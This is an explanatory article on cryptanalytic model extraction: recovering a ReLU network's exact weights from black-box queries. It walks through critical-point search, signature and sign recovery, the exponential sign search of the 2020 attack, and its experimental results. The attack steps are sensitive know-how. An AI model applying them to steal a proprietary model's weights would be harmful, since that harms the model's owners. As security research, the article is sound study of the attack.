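# The cost of recovering a neural network's exact weights: exponential or polynomial in width

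## Exact weight recovery and how its cost is counted

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, its weights and biases, and training searches for good values for them. Because training is expensive, companies often keep these values secret and let customers only send inputs and receive outputs. Model extraction is the attempt to rebuild the secret network from such exchanges. Mathematicians and cryptographers took up versions of the problem in the early 1990s. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, argued that it is really a codebreaking problem. In a chosen-plaintext attack, a codebreaker picks messages, looks at their encrypted forms and works back to the key. In model extraction, the weights take the place of the key, and the black box that holds the secret network and answers the attacker's inputs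 is called the oracle. Unlike ciphers, neural networks are not designed to withstand such attacks. Researchers still disagree about how fast the attacker's work grows as the network gets larger.

### ReLU networks and their bends

Most of this work concerns fully connected ReLU networks. Layer number $j$ of such a network takes a list of numbers $z$ and computes

$$f_j(z) = A^{(j)}z + b^{(j)},$$

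where $A^{(j)}$ is a matrix of weights and $b^{(j)}$ a list of biases. Each row of the matrix belongs to one neuron and holds that neuron's incoming weights, one for every number the layer receives. The neuron's outgoing weights, by which the next layer multiplies its result, form a column of the next matrix. In a hidden layer each neuron's value then passes through the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, $\sigma(t)=\max(t,0)$, which keeps a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. A network with $k$ hidden layers alternates the two operations,

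$$f = f_{k+1}\circ\sigma\circ f_k\circ\cdots\circ\sigma\circ f_1,$$

which one reads from right to left; the last layer has no ReLU. Width is the number of neurons in a hidden layer, and depth is the number of hidden layers, though some papers count the output layer too.

The shorthand 784-128-1 describes a network with 784 inputs (the pixels of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit), one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and one output. Its two matrices hold 784 × 128 + 128 × 1 = 100,480 weights, and it also has 129 biases.

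A much smaller network shows the property on which the attacks rest. It has one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x).$$

Neuron 1 has incoming weight 2, bias −2 and outgoing weight 1. Neuron 2 has incoming weight −1, bias 3 and outgoing weight 2. Below $x=1$ only neuron 2 is active, and the output is $6-2x$. Between 1 and 3 both neurons are active and their slopes cancel, so the output stays at 4. Above 3 only neuron 1 is active, and the output is $2x-2$. The graph therefore has three straight pieces, with bends at $x=1$, where neuron 1 switches on, and $x=3$, where neuron 2 switches off.

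A critical point of a neuron is an input at which the neuron's value before the ReLU is exactly zero; Carlini and colleagues call this a "witness". The neuron is active when the value is positive and inactive when it is negative. At each bend, the slope of the output changes by the neuron's outgoing weight times the size of its incoming weight, which is 1 × 2 at the first bend and 2 × 1 at the second. An attacker who measures the slope just before and just after a bend can subtract one from the other to isolate a single neuron's contribution, because all the other neurons contribute equally to both slopes.

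Larger networks behave the same way in more dimensions. As long as no neuron changes state, the matrices multiply out and the whole network reduces to one map, $f(x)=\Gamma x+\beta$. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) calls the largest set of inputs that share one pattern of active and inactive neurons a linear region. Exactly one neuron switches where two neighbouring regions meet, and the surface between them is an activation boundary. The boundaries of first-layer neurons are flat. The boundary of a deeper neuron bends wherever it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer, so its shape in input space depends on weights in several layers. Attackers therefore "peel" the network from the input side. They recover the first layer completely, remove it, and treat the second layer as the new first one.

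### What "exact" can mean

Even a perfect attack cannot return the original list of weights, because many lists give the same function. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, dismissed literally exact extraction as a strawman for this reason. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) lists two well-known operations that leave the function unchanged. The first is reordering the neurons of a hidden layer along with their incoming and outgoing weights. The second is multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a number $c>0$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$. As *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) explains, reordering works with any activation function, but rescaling depends on the fact that $\mathrm{ReLU}(ct)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$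 for positive $c$ and fails for smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

A negative $c$ changes the function. In the table below, only the term for neuron 1 of the small example varies, and neuron 2 stays the same.

| Term for neuron 1 | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) | f(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2x − 2), the original | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| ½ ReLU(4x − 4), with c = 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
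| −ReLU(−2x + 2), with c = −1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU(−2x + 2), only incoming weight and bias negated | 8 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With $c=2$, every output stays the same. With $c=-1$, the neuron is active below 1 instead of above it, and $f(4)$ falls from 6 to 0.

The bottom row is the difficult case for an attacker. Its graph has slopes −4, −2 and 0, while the original has slopes −2, 0 and 2. Both graphs bend at the same two places, and the slope rises by 2 at each. The two functions differ by the straight line $2x-2$, which has no bend, so an attacker who measures only bends cannot tell them apart. In this toy network, evaluating $f(4)$ once is enough to distinguish them. In a deep network, the attacker cannot compare them so directly, because layers they do not yet know lie between the neuron and the output.

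The attacks therefore recover each neuron in two steps. The first finds the neuron's signature, which is its incoming weights up to an unknown non-zero factor. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) normalizes the signature by dividing every weight by the first, so incoming weights (2, −4, 1) have the signature (1, −2, 0.5). A different neuron, with weights (−2, 4, −1), has the same signature. The second step finds the neuron's sign, which is whether the unknown factor is positive or negative. The sign is only one bit per neuron, but a layer of $d$ neurons has $2^d$ possible combinations of signs. The attacker has to find the right combination before peeling off the layer, because a wrong sign would make the inputs computed for the next layer wrong.

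Two networks can compute the same function even when their weights differ by more than reordering and positive rescaling. For example, Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that one can merge two identical neurons, or delete a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero. Grillo and Montúfar proved in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) that every architecture whose input and hidden layers have width at least two has an open set (a whole region) of weight settings in which the function determines the weights up to reordering and rescaling. In that region, the function has as many independent parameters as the network has weights and biases, minus one for each hidden neuron, which is 100,481 out of 100,609 for a 784-128-1 network. But they also constructed networks that no smaller sub-network can replace and whose weights can still vary in ways other than rescaling without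 changing the output. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that no general description of this freedom is known for networks with more than one hidden layer. Carlini and colleagues seem to have encountered it in practice, since some of their copies matched the oracle to within $2^{-45}$ on almost all inputs, yet their procedure for aligning the two sets of weights failed.

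For these reasons researchers judge success by comparing functions. In the definition of Carlini and colleagues, two networks $f$ and $g$ are $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-functionally equivalent on a set $S$ of inputs if

$$\Pr_{x\in S}\big[\,|f(x)-g(x)|\le\varepsilon\,\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the copy may exceed it. For the 784-128-1 digit network, Carlini and colleagues reported an $\varepsilon$ of $2^{-26.4}$, roughly one part in a hundred million, at $\delta=10^{-9}$, which they obtained by comparing outputs on a billion inputs. A guarantee for every input, with $\delta=0$, is harder to get. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is NP-hard even with access to both sets of weights, which means that no efficient general method is known. Carlini and colleagues therefore computed an upper bound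 on $\varepsilon$ instead, which was $2^{-24.7}$ for this network.

Functional equivalence is a much stricter goal than that of the familiar kind of model theft, in which the thief trains an imitation on the oracle's answers. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two weaker aims: task accuracy, which means doing the job as well as the original, and fidelity, which means giving the same predictions, mistakes included, on inputs of some chosen kind. Neither requires the right weights. In the small example above, a copy that always outputs 4 agrees with the oracle on inputs between 1 and 3 and is wrong everywhere else. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026), which combines weight recovery with training on predicted labels, makes the same point about its own results, that agreement of predictions does not identify a network's parameters.

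### What the attacker may do

Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker can submit any real-valued input, even one that doesn't look like a picture of a digit. The attacker needs this freedom because the weights determine where the critical points lie, and the attack requires minute steps to either side of them. The oracle returns the network's exact numerical output, computed in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic (about 16 significant digits), with no rounding or noise. The attacker also knows the network's architecture, meaning its depth and the width of every layer.

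Canales-Martínez and colleagues go further and assume in their analysis that both the oracle and the attacker calculate with infinite precision, with each operation taking one unit of time. In practice, 64 bits were enough for their test network, which had eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, but they warn that much deeper networks may need more because rounding errors accumulate. They expect the number of bits needed to grow only polynomially with the size of the network. This is plausible because the attack uses polynomially many operations, but they do not prove it, and any claim that the attack runs in polynomial time on real hardware depends on it.

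Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, do not need to know the architecture. They guess that a layer has one neuron, run part of the attack, and raise the guess by one until the intermediate results show the pattern of a correct width. They report complete attacks on a range of networks. Other researchers replace the raw-output setting, in which the oracle returns the network's numerical outputs, with the label-only setting, which the papers call "hard-label", in which it returns only the predicted class. This requires a weaker definition of equivalence, because labels alone cannot determine the scores. Adding the same quantity to every class's score, or multiplying all scores by the same positive number, leaves every label unchanged. *End-to-End Hard-Label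 Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) therefore measures success by how often the labels agree.

### Queries, time, width and depth

The cost of an attack is measured by the number of queries and the computing time. Queries are the inputs the attacker submits to the oracle. Computing time is how long the attacker's own machines take to choose those inputs and analyze the answers.

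A cost is polynomial in $n$ if it is bounded by a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. It is exponential if it multiplies by some factor greater than one each time $n$ grows by a fixed amount, as $2^n$ does. For a network of width $d$, solving $d$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns by standard methods takes on the order of $d^3$ steps, which is 8,000 at width 20 and about 17 million at width 256. Trying all $2^d$ combinations of signs takes about a million trials at width 20 and about $10^{77}$ at width 256, which no conceivable computer could finish.

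Since each query takes at least one step, an attack with exponentially many queries also needs exponential time. An attack can also take exponential time without exponentially many queries, because the attacker can test any number of sign combinations against the same stored answers. Carlini and colleagues describe sign recovery in the general form of their 2020 attack as needing "a linear number of queries and exponential work".

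Statements about cost need to treat width and depth separately. An attacker who tries all sign combinations in one layer, peels it off and moves on to the next makes at most $r\cdot 2^d$ trials for $r$ layers of width $d$, which is exponential in width but only linear in depth. Now suppose that some neuron in layer $r$ switches state on only one random input in $2^r$. An attacker who relies on random inputs then needs around $2^r$ queries to see it switch, about a million at a depth of 20, however narrow the layers are. This makes both the number of queries and the running time exponential in depth. Papers often express cost in terms of the total number of neurons, which hides the difference between width and depth. At a fixed width, the number of neurons grows in proportion to depth, so an attack whose cost is exponential in depth is not polynomial in the number of neurons.

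Carlini and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the general attack on a deep network takes few queries but time exponential in the width of a layer. Canales-Martínez and colleagues hold that polynomially many queries and polynomial time are enough when the oracle returns raw outputs, and *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) extends the claim to oracles that return only labels. Ito and colleagues reply that label-only extraction is polynomial for only some networks, because the number of queries needed to see certain neurons switch can grow exponentially with depth.

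## The 2020 attack and why it needed time exponential in width

By 2019 an attacker could recover the weights of a network with one hidden layer using ordinary queries. Jagielski and colleagues, who had built such an attack, listed the obstacles to attacking deeper networks. An attacker who finds a critical point in a deep network does not know which layer the switching neuron belongs to. They also cannot set a deeper neuron's inputs directly, because those inputs are the outputs of other neurons. Small numerical errors in the first layer grow in every later one. Carlini and colleagues overcame these obstacles well enough to recover small networks with up to three hidden layers, and presented their attack at CRYPTO 2020. The attack recovers each layer's signatures first and then its signs. According to the 2020 paper, only recovering the signs takes exponential work.

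### Finding critical points along a line

The attacker picks a random input $x_0$ and a random direction $v$, and queries the oracle at points $x_0+tv$ for different values of $t$. Along this line the output is piecewise linear in $t$, and every bend is a critical point of some neuron. To find the bends, the attacker can compare the slopes at the two ends of an interval. If the slopes differ, the interval contains at least one bend, and the attacker halves it and repeats. Each further binary digit of precision takes about one more query.

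Jagielski and colleagues found a shortcut that needs only a handful of queries per bend, and Carlini and colleagues adapted it. Suppose the interval from $t_1$ to $t_2$ contains exactly one bend. The attacker measures the output and the slope at each end, $y_1, m_1$ and $y_2, m_2$. These fix two straight lines, which meet at

$$t^* = t_1+\frac{y_2-y_1-(t_2-t_1)\,m_2}{m_1-m_2}.$$

The attacker then queries the oracle at $t^*$ and checks that the output agrees with the height at which the lines meet.

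The two-neuron example $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-2)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3-x)$, which bends at 1 and 3, shows both outcomes. On the interval from $x=0$ to $x=2$, the end values are 6 and 4, and the end slopes are −2 and 0. The formula gives a bend at $x=1$ with a predicted output of 4, which a query to the oracle confirms. On the interval from $x=0$ to $x=4$, both end values are 6, and the end slopes are −2 and 2. The formula gives a bend at $x=2$ with a predicted output of 2, but the true output there is 4. The mismatch means the interval contains more than one bend, so the attacker splits it. The check can pass by accident when there are several bends, though Carlini and colleagues never saw this happen in practice.

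In a network with one hidden layer, a long enough line crosses every neuron's boundary exactly once, unless it is parallel to one of them. In a deeper network, the attacker draws many lines. If each critical point is about equally likely to belong to any of the $N$ neurons, well over $N\log N$ critical points will probably include at least two for every neuron.

### Reading weight ratios from a change of slope

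Take a network with one hidden layer and an input $x^*$ that is a critical point of neuron $j$ and of no other neuron. Write $a_{j,i}$ for the weight from input coordinate $i$ into neuron $j$, and $c_j$ for the neuron's outgoing weight. Near $x^*$, the slope of the output along coordinate $i$ is a sum over the active neurons:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}=\sum_{m\ \text{active}} c_m\,a_{m,i}.$$

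The attacker measures this slope at two points very close to $x^*$, one on each side of neuron $j$'s boundary. Call the results $\alpha_i^+$ and $\alpha_i^-$. If the two points are close enough together, every other neuron is in the same state at both, and its term cancels when the attacker subtracts. Only neuron $j$ remains:

$$\alpha_i^+-\alpha_i^-=\pm\,c_j\,a_{j,i}.$$

The attacker knows neither $c_j$ nor on which side the neuron is active, which is why the sign in front is uncertain. Both unknowns are the same for every coordinate, however, so they disappear when the attacker divides the result for coordinate $k$ by the result for coordinate $i$:

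$$\frac{\alpha_k^+-\alpha_k^-}{\alpha_i^+-\alpha_i^-}=\frac{a_{j,k}}{a_{j,i}}.$$

For a neuron with incoming weights (2, −4, 1) and outgoing weight 3, the three slope changes are either 6, −12 and 3 or −6, 12 and −3. Dividing by the first entry gives (1, −2, 0.5) in both cases. This vector is the neuron's signature, and the division that removes $c_j$ also removes the sign. The neuron's value at $x^*$ is zero, so $b_j=-\sum_i a_{j,i}x^*_i$, which gives the bias up to the same unknown factor.

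With 64-bit arithmetic, Carlini and colleagues instead step away from $x^*$ along coordinate $i$ itself and measure the slope in that direction, which allows much larger steps and so more accurate slopes. This gives the sizes of the changes, 6, 12 and 3 in the example, but not their relative signs. To recover the signs, the attacker moves along two coordinates at once. Moving along the first and second changes the slope by 3 × |2 − 4| = 6, which is less than 6 + 12, so those two weights have opposite signs. Moving along the first and third changes it by 9 = 6 + 3, so those two have the same sign.

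The formula also works for first-layer neurons in a deep network. No neuron in a later layer switches near $x^*$, so the later layers act as a fixed linear map. This map replaces $c_j$ with another unknown number, which cancels in the same way.

### Recognising the layer by repeated signatures

The attacker does not know which critical points belong to the first layer, so they apply the formula to all of them. Two critical points of the same first-layer neuron give the same signature, because that neuron's boundary is flat. A deeper neuron's boundary tilts differently depending on which earlier neurons are active, so two of its critical points generally give unrelated signatures. The attacker therefore keeps only the signatures that recur. Carlini and colleagues consider it exceedingly unlikely that critical points of deeper neurons would give matching signatures by chance, but they do not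 prove a bound on the probability.

*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) describes a way to separate the layers by geometry instead. Rolnick and Körding fitted a flat surface to the bends found near one critical point, then tested distant points on that surface. If the network bends there too, the whole flat surface is a boundary and the neuron belongs to the first layer.

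### Linear equations and partial signatures in deeper layers

Suppose the attacker has fully recovered the layers before layer $j$ and now wants the incoming weights $w$ of a neuron in layer $j$. The attacker can no longer change the neuron's inputs one at a time, but can use the recovered layers to compute the change $h$ that any small change $\delta$ in the network's input causes in the values entering layer $j$. The neuron's value then changes by $w\cdot h$ (the sum of each weight times the change in its input), and the slope of the output along $\delta$ jumps by an unknown constant times $w\cdot h$ as the network's input crosses the neuron's boundary.

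The attacker therefore chooses random directions $\delta_1,\delta_2,\dots$, measures the jump $y_i$ for each one at the same two points beside the critical point, and solves

$$h_i\cdot w=y_i\qquad\text{for all } i.$$

An attacker with as many independent equations as unknown weights can use linear algebra to find $w$ up to a constant factor, without isolating any single input.

But at a typical critical point, about half the neurons in the preceding layer are inactive. They output zero before and after the small change, so the equations contain no information about the weights attached to them. The attacker therefore gets only a partial signature. A different critical point of the same neuron gives a partial signature with different gaps, and the attacker can merge the two where they overlap.

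Suppose the full weights are (2, −4, 1, 3). At one critical point the fourth input is inactive, and the attacker recovers (1, −2, 0.5, ?). At another the first input is inactive, and the attacker recovers (?, 1, −0.25, −0.75). Each list is scaled so that its first known entry is 1. Multiplying the second list by −2 gives (?, −2, 0.5, 1.5), which matches the first list in the two positions where both have known entries. The merged signature is (1, −2, 0.5, 1.5).

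The attacker can also use the overlap to check whether the two lists come from the same neuron. If no single factor makes the shared positions match, the critical points belong to different neurons or to a later layer. Some factor always fits a single shared position, so Carlini and colleagues require agreement on more than $\log d_0$ positions, where $d_0$ is the number of network inputs. They treat entries as equal when they differ by less than $10^{-5}$, link every pair of lists that agrees on enough positions, and assign each connected group to one neuron. A separate step then makes the recovered weights more precise before rounding errors can spread to the next layer.

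Once the attacker also has the signs and has peeled the layer off, later searches need fewer queries, because the attacker can calculate where the recovered neurons switch along a new line and search only the stretches in between. The output layer has no ReLU, so it needs no sign step. Its result is a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs, so a least-squares fit to queries the attacker has already made gives its weights with the correct signs.

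### The preimage test for signs

Finding the signs is easy in some networks, for example when the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. To find the sign of neuron $i$ in that layer, the attacker starts with a critical point $x^*$, where the neuron's value is zero. The attacker gives every recovered signature a provisional sign and calculates the layer's values at $x^*$. They then solve a system of linear equations for an input $x_+$ at which neuron $i$'s calculated value is +1 and the other neurons' values are the same as at $x^*$. This input is called a preimage of those values. They also solve for an input $x_-$ at which neuron $i$'s calculated value is −1 instead.

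If the provisional sign is right, the neuron's true value at $x_-$ is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the oracle gives the same answer at $x_-$ as at $x^*$. If the sign is wrong, the true value is −1 at $x_+$ instead, and the answer there matches the one at $x^*$. The other neurons' signs do not matter, because their values do not change. Jagielski and colleagues had used almost the same test on networks with one hidden layer.

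The test handles each neuron separately, using a few queries and one system of equations. A layer of 256 neurons requires solving 256 systems, each taking about 17 million steps. The total is about 4.3 billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

The attack needs enough freedom to change one neuron's value while keeping the others fixed. The two-neuron example has one input and a hidden layer of width two, so the neurons' values are $2x-2$ and $3-x$, and any change in $x$ changes both. Networks like this, with a hidden layer wider than the input, are called expansive. In deeper networks, to produce chosen values in layer $j$, the attacker must also find suitable outputs of layer $j-1$, none of which can be negative, because a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Networks whose layers shrink enough for this to work are called contractive. Carlini and colleagues point out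 that keeping each layer no wider than the one before is not enough. Canales-Martínez and colleagues say the width must fall by roughly half at every layer, because inactive neurons take away the attacker's control over later layers.

An attacker can tell which case applies without making any queries, by trying to compute the preimages from the recovered layers. If that fails, they need another way to find the signs. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that it would usually fail, since almost all interesting networks in practice are expansive. In slides for the CRYPTO talk, Carlini (2020) listed unreachable hidden states and limited floating-point precision as the key challenges behind most of the technical work.

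### Trying every combination of signs

For all other networks, the 2020 attack uses an exhaustive search for the signs. The attacker tests each of the $2^d$ possible sign combinations for a layer of $d$ neurons against stored data.

The test is simplest for the last hidden layer. For each combination, the attacker computes the layer's outputs on more than $d$ stored inputs and tries to fit the oracle's answers as a linear function of those outputs. Only the right combination should give an exact fit.

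In earlier layers this test fails, because unknown layers with ReLUs of their own lie between the layer and the output. The attacker could carry each guess forward and try to recover the next layer with it, but that would take fresh queries for every guess and make the number of queries exponential too. Carlini and colleagues avoid this by using a single neuron in the next layer. Let $g(x)$ be the list of outputs of the current layer, and let $w$ and $b$ be the unknown weights and bias of the next-layer neuron. At every critical point $x_i$ of that neuron,

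$$w\cdot g(x_i)+b=0,$$

with the same $w$ and $b$ each time. For each guess of the signs, the attacker calculates $g(x_i)$ and checks whether any $w$ and $b$, not all zero, satisfy all the equations together. The equations have $d+1$ unknowns, so the attacker needs at least $d+1$ critical points. With fewer, a non-zero solution always exists and every guess passes.

A layer with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand, though in practice the preimage test would be enough because the layer is contractive. Suppose its true outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(y)$. The attacker knows that the neurons switch at $x=0$ and $y=0$, but not on which side each is active. A neuron in the next layer has the value $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-2$. The attacker does not know this formula but has found three of the neuron's critical points, (−1, 1), (1, ½)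 and (2, −1).

| Guessed signs | Layer outputs at (−1, 1) | Layer outputs at (1, ½) | Layer outputs at (2, −1) | Non-zero solution for w and b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +, + | (0, 1) | (1, ½) | (2, 0) | w = (1, 2), b = −2 |
| −, + | (1, 1) | (0, ½) | (0, 0) | none |
| +, − | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | none |
| −, − | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | none |

In the second row, the point (2, −1) forces $b=0$, then (1, ½) forces the second weight to zero, and (−1, 1) forces the first weight to zero. Only the correct signs give a usable solution, and that solution is also the signature of the next-layer neuron.

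If all three critical points had come from the region where $x$ is negative and $y$ is positive, for example (−1, 1), (−2, 1) and (−3, 1), all four guesses would have passed. So the attacker needs, for each neuron in the layer, at least one point where the neuron's value is positive and one where it is negative. Carlini and colleagues call a set of points like this "fully diverse".

### Collecting the points by following a bent boundary

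Searching along random lines would eventually find these points, but the attacker would not know which of them belonged to the same next-layer neuron. Carlini and colleagues therefore start from one critical point and trace its neuron's boundary through input space.

To get a starting point, the attacker discards every critical point at which a neuron in an already recovered layer has value zero. This works even for the layer whose signs are still unknown, because reversing a neuron's sign does not move its boundary. The remaining critical points belong to the next layer or to later ones. The attacker picks one, estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary there, and moves along the boundary. A next-layer neuron's boundary should stay straight until a recovered neuron switches on or off, then bend at that point. If the boundary behaves differently, the neuron is probably in a later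 layer, and the attacker tries another critical point.

The attacker then repeats the following steps:

1. From the current point, choose a direction that stays on the boundary. Calculate from the recovered layers how far one can go before one of their neurons switches. This takes no queries.
2. Move to that place, where the traced neuron and the recovered neuron both have value zero. The boundary bends here.
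3. Query the oracle along a short line just beyond the switch, parallel to the boundary that was crossed, to find where the traced boundary continues.
4. Store the new point and go on from there.

In the small example, the boundary runs from the left along $y=1$ to (0, 1), where the first neuron switches on and the boundary bends. It does not continue straight to (1, 1), because the next-layer neuron's value there is 1, not 0. A search along the line $x=0.01$ finds the boundary at $y=0.995$, so it now slopes downward. The attacker follows it through (1, ½) to (2, 0), where the second neuron switches off, and then straight down through (2, −1). All three points in the table lie on this one path.

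With limited precision, a short line just beyond the bend is unreliable, so Carlini and colleagues search around the edge of a small square centred on the bend. The edge crosses each of the two boundaries twice. The attacker keeps doubling the square's size while these are the only four crossings, because a larger square gives a more accurate direction.

For an input with $d_0$ coordinates, there are $d_0-1$ independent directions along the boundary. Moving along it at random would eventually produce a fully diverse collection, but very slowly. At each step, Carlini and colleagues draw 1,000 random directions and take the one that comes closest to switching a neuron they have seen in only one state. They report that choosing the direction carefully reduces the number of queries by several orders of magnitude.

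### Why the exponent is the width of one layer

Every guess uses the same stored critical points, so only the computing time grows as $2^d$ times the time needed to solve one system of equations.

The exponent is the width of a single layer because each layer has its own test, so the costs of successive layers add up and do not multiply. For hidden layers of widths $d_1,\dots,d_k$ that all require exhaustive search, the number of combinations is

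$$2^{d_1}+2^{d_2}+\dots+2^{d_k},$$

and not $2^{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_k}$. Eight layers of 256 neurons require about $8\times2^{256}=2^{259}$ trials, or $9\times10^{77}$. If the attacker could test the signs only for the whole network at once, the number would be $2^{2048}$, or about $3\times10^{616}$.

Recovering a network with 160 hidden neurons therefore takes about 8.4 million trials if the neurons are in eight layers of 20, but about $1.5\times10^{48}$ if they are all in one layer, unless that layer's input is wide enough for the preimage test.

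The table below gives search times for a hypothetical computer that tests a billion combinations per second. This speed is generous, because at width 64 a single test takes on the order of 260,000 arithmetic steps, so the computer would have to perform about $2.6\times10^{14}$ steps per second.

| Width of the layer | Combinations of signs | Time for one layer | Time for eight layers |
|---|---|---|---|
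| 20 | 1.0 × 10⁶ | 0.001 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 64 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years | 4,700 years |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.7 × 10⁶⁰ years | 2.9 × 10⁶¹ years |

A computer a thousand times faster would allow the attacker to add only about ten neurons per layer in the same time.

### What the 2020 experiments covered

Carlini and colleagues ran the attack on six small networks and compared it with the two earlier attacks where those applied. In the table, the error is the $\varepsilon$ such that the copy's output differs from the original's by more than $\varepsilon$ on at most one input in a billion. The worst-case error is an upper bound on this difference for all inputs in the tested region.

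| Network | Weights | Attack | Queries | Error | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Jagielski and colleagues | 301,000 | 9.2 | 23 |
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | Carlini and colleagues | 602,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Jagielski and colleagues | 1.2 million | 28 | 34 |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | Carlini and colleagues | 3.0 million | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
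| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Rolnick and Körding | 4.2 million | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.09 |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | Carlini and colleagues | 66,000 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Rolnick and Körding | 34 million | failed in ten attempts | failed in ten attempts |
| 10-20-20-1 | 620 | Carlini and colleagues | 140,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | Carlini and colleagues | 228,000 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
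| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | Carlini and colleagues | 371,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

(For 10-20-20-1 the published table gives 420 parameters, but the three weight matrices hold 200 + 400 + 20 = 620.)

Carlini and colleagues claimed a hundredfold saving in queries over earlier work. This applies to the deeper networks, where the saving is about 64-fold for 10-10-10-1 and about 240-fold for 10-20-20-1. On the networks with one hidden layer, their attack used 2 to 2.5 times as many queries as that of Jagielski and colleagues but was more accurate.

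The large errors in the rows for Jagielski and colleagues seem inconsistent with the accuracy they reported. They had recovered the first weight matrix to an average precision of 23 binary digits. On the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, their copies chose the same label as the original every time for networks of up to 50,000 parameters, and 99.98% of the time at 100,000. Much of the difference is explained by an error they described, in which about one slope estimate in 10,000 was wrong and made one of a neuron's weights wrong. The attacker calculates the neuron's bias from its weights, so the bias was wrong too, which affected every calculation involving that neuron. Such errors have little effect on an average over all weights or on the choice of label, but they dominate a comparison of exact outputs.

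The experiments provide limited evidence about sign recovery. The largest network, 784-128-1, is contractive because its hidden layer is much narrower than its input, so the preimage test is enough and the attacker does not have to search $2^{128}$ combinations. Carlini and colleagues recovered it in under an hour. The 10-20-20-1 network, which has 620 weights, is expansive because each hidden layer has 20 neurons and there are only 10 inputs. Searching all the signs in both hidden layers takes only about two million trials. Carlini and colleagues do not state which sign test they used for each network, but none of the six has an expansive layer wider than 20. The attack therefore worked on expansive layers narrow enough for an exponential search to be fast, and the conclusion that it would fail at width 256 comes from counting the combinations.

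That count describes one procedure and does not prove that the problem itself is hard. Rolnick and Körding had already outlined a way to find the signs without a search. They also followed a neuron's bent boundary, but they measured how sharply it turned wherever it crossed the boundary of a neuron in the preceding layer, because the turn reveals the weight between the two neurons. Given those weights, the tilt of the boundary at each visited point gives a set of linear equations in the preceding layer's signs. There are more equations than unknowns, so the attacker can solve for all the signs together.

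Rolnick and Körding's proof assumes that the boundary being followed crosses the boundary of every neuron in the preceding layer. They acknowledged that some pairs of boundaries never meet, and in their experiments a small fraction of second-layer weights stayed unidentified. They recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, but the second layer only in two-layer networks whose first layer had 10 neurons. So in 2020 there was a theoretical method for finding signs without exhaustive search, but nobody had shown it working in a deep, wide network. Carlini and colleagues expected better cryptanalytic techniques to reduce the computing time. Three years later, Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced the search with methods that they showed run in polynomial time under their assumptions.

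## How depth and width limit the attacker's control of a layer

The preimage test works only if the attacker can change one neuron's value while the others in its layer stay fixed. Deeper layers receive only what the earlier ReLUs pass on, and in most networks this leaves the attacker too few ways to change the values in those layers.

### Degrees of freedom

Suppose the attacker has recovered layers 1 to $i-1$ and is working on layer $i$. Close to almost any input $x$, no recovered neuron switches, and the recovered layers act on small changes as a single matrix:

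$$\Gamma = I^{(i-1)}A^{(i-1)}\cdots I^{(1)}A^{(1)}.$$

Here $I^{(j)}$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in layer $j$ and a 0 for each inactive one. A small change $\Delta$ in the network's input changes the numbers entering layer $i$ by $\Gamma\Delta$. Canales-Martínez and colleagues use the term "space of control" for the set of all changes the attacker can produce this way. The attacker's degrees of freedom at layer $i$ are the number of independent directions in this space, which is the rank of $\Gamma$.

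Each inactive neuron turns one row of the product into zeros. Later layers cannot restore the lost rank, because two input changes that have the same effect on the numbers entering layer 2 also have the same effect on everything after it. The rank is therefore at most the number of active neurons in whichever earlier layer has the fewest, and it usually equals that number. It also cannot exceed the number of network inputs. In a 100-200-200-200-10 network, for example, the attacker never has more than 100 degrees of freedom at a layer of 200 neurons.

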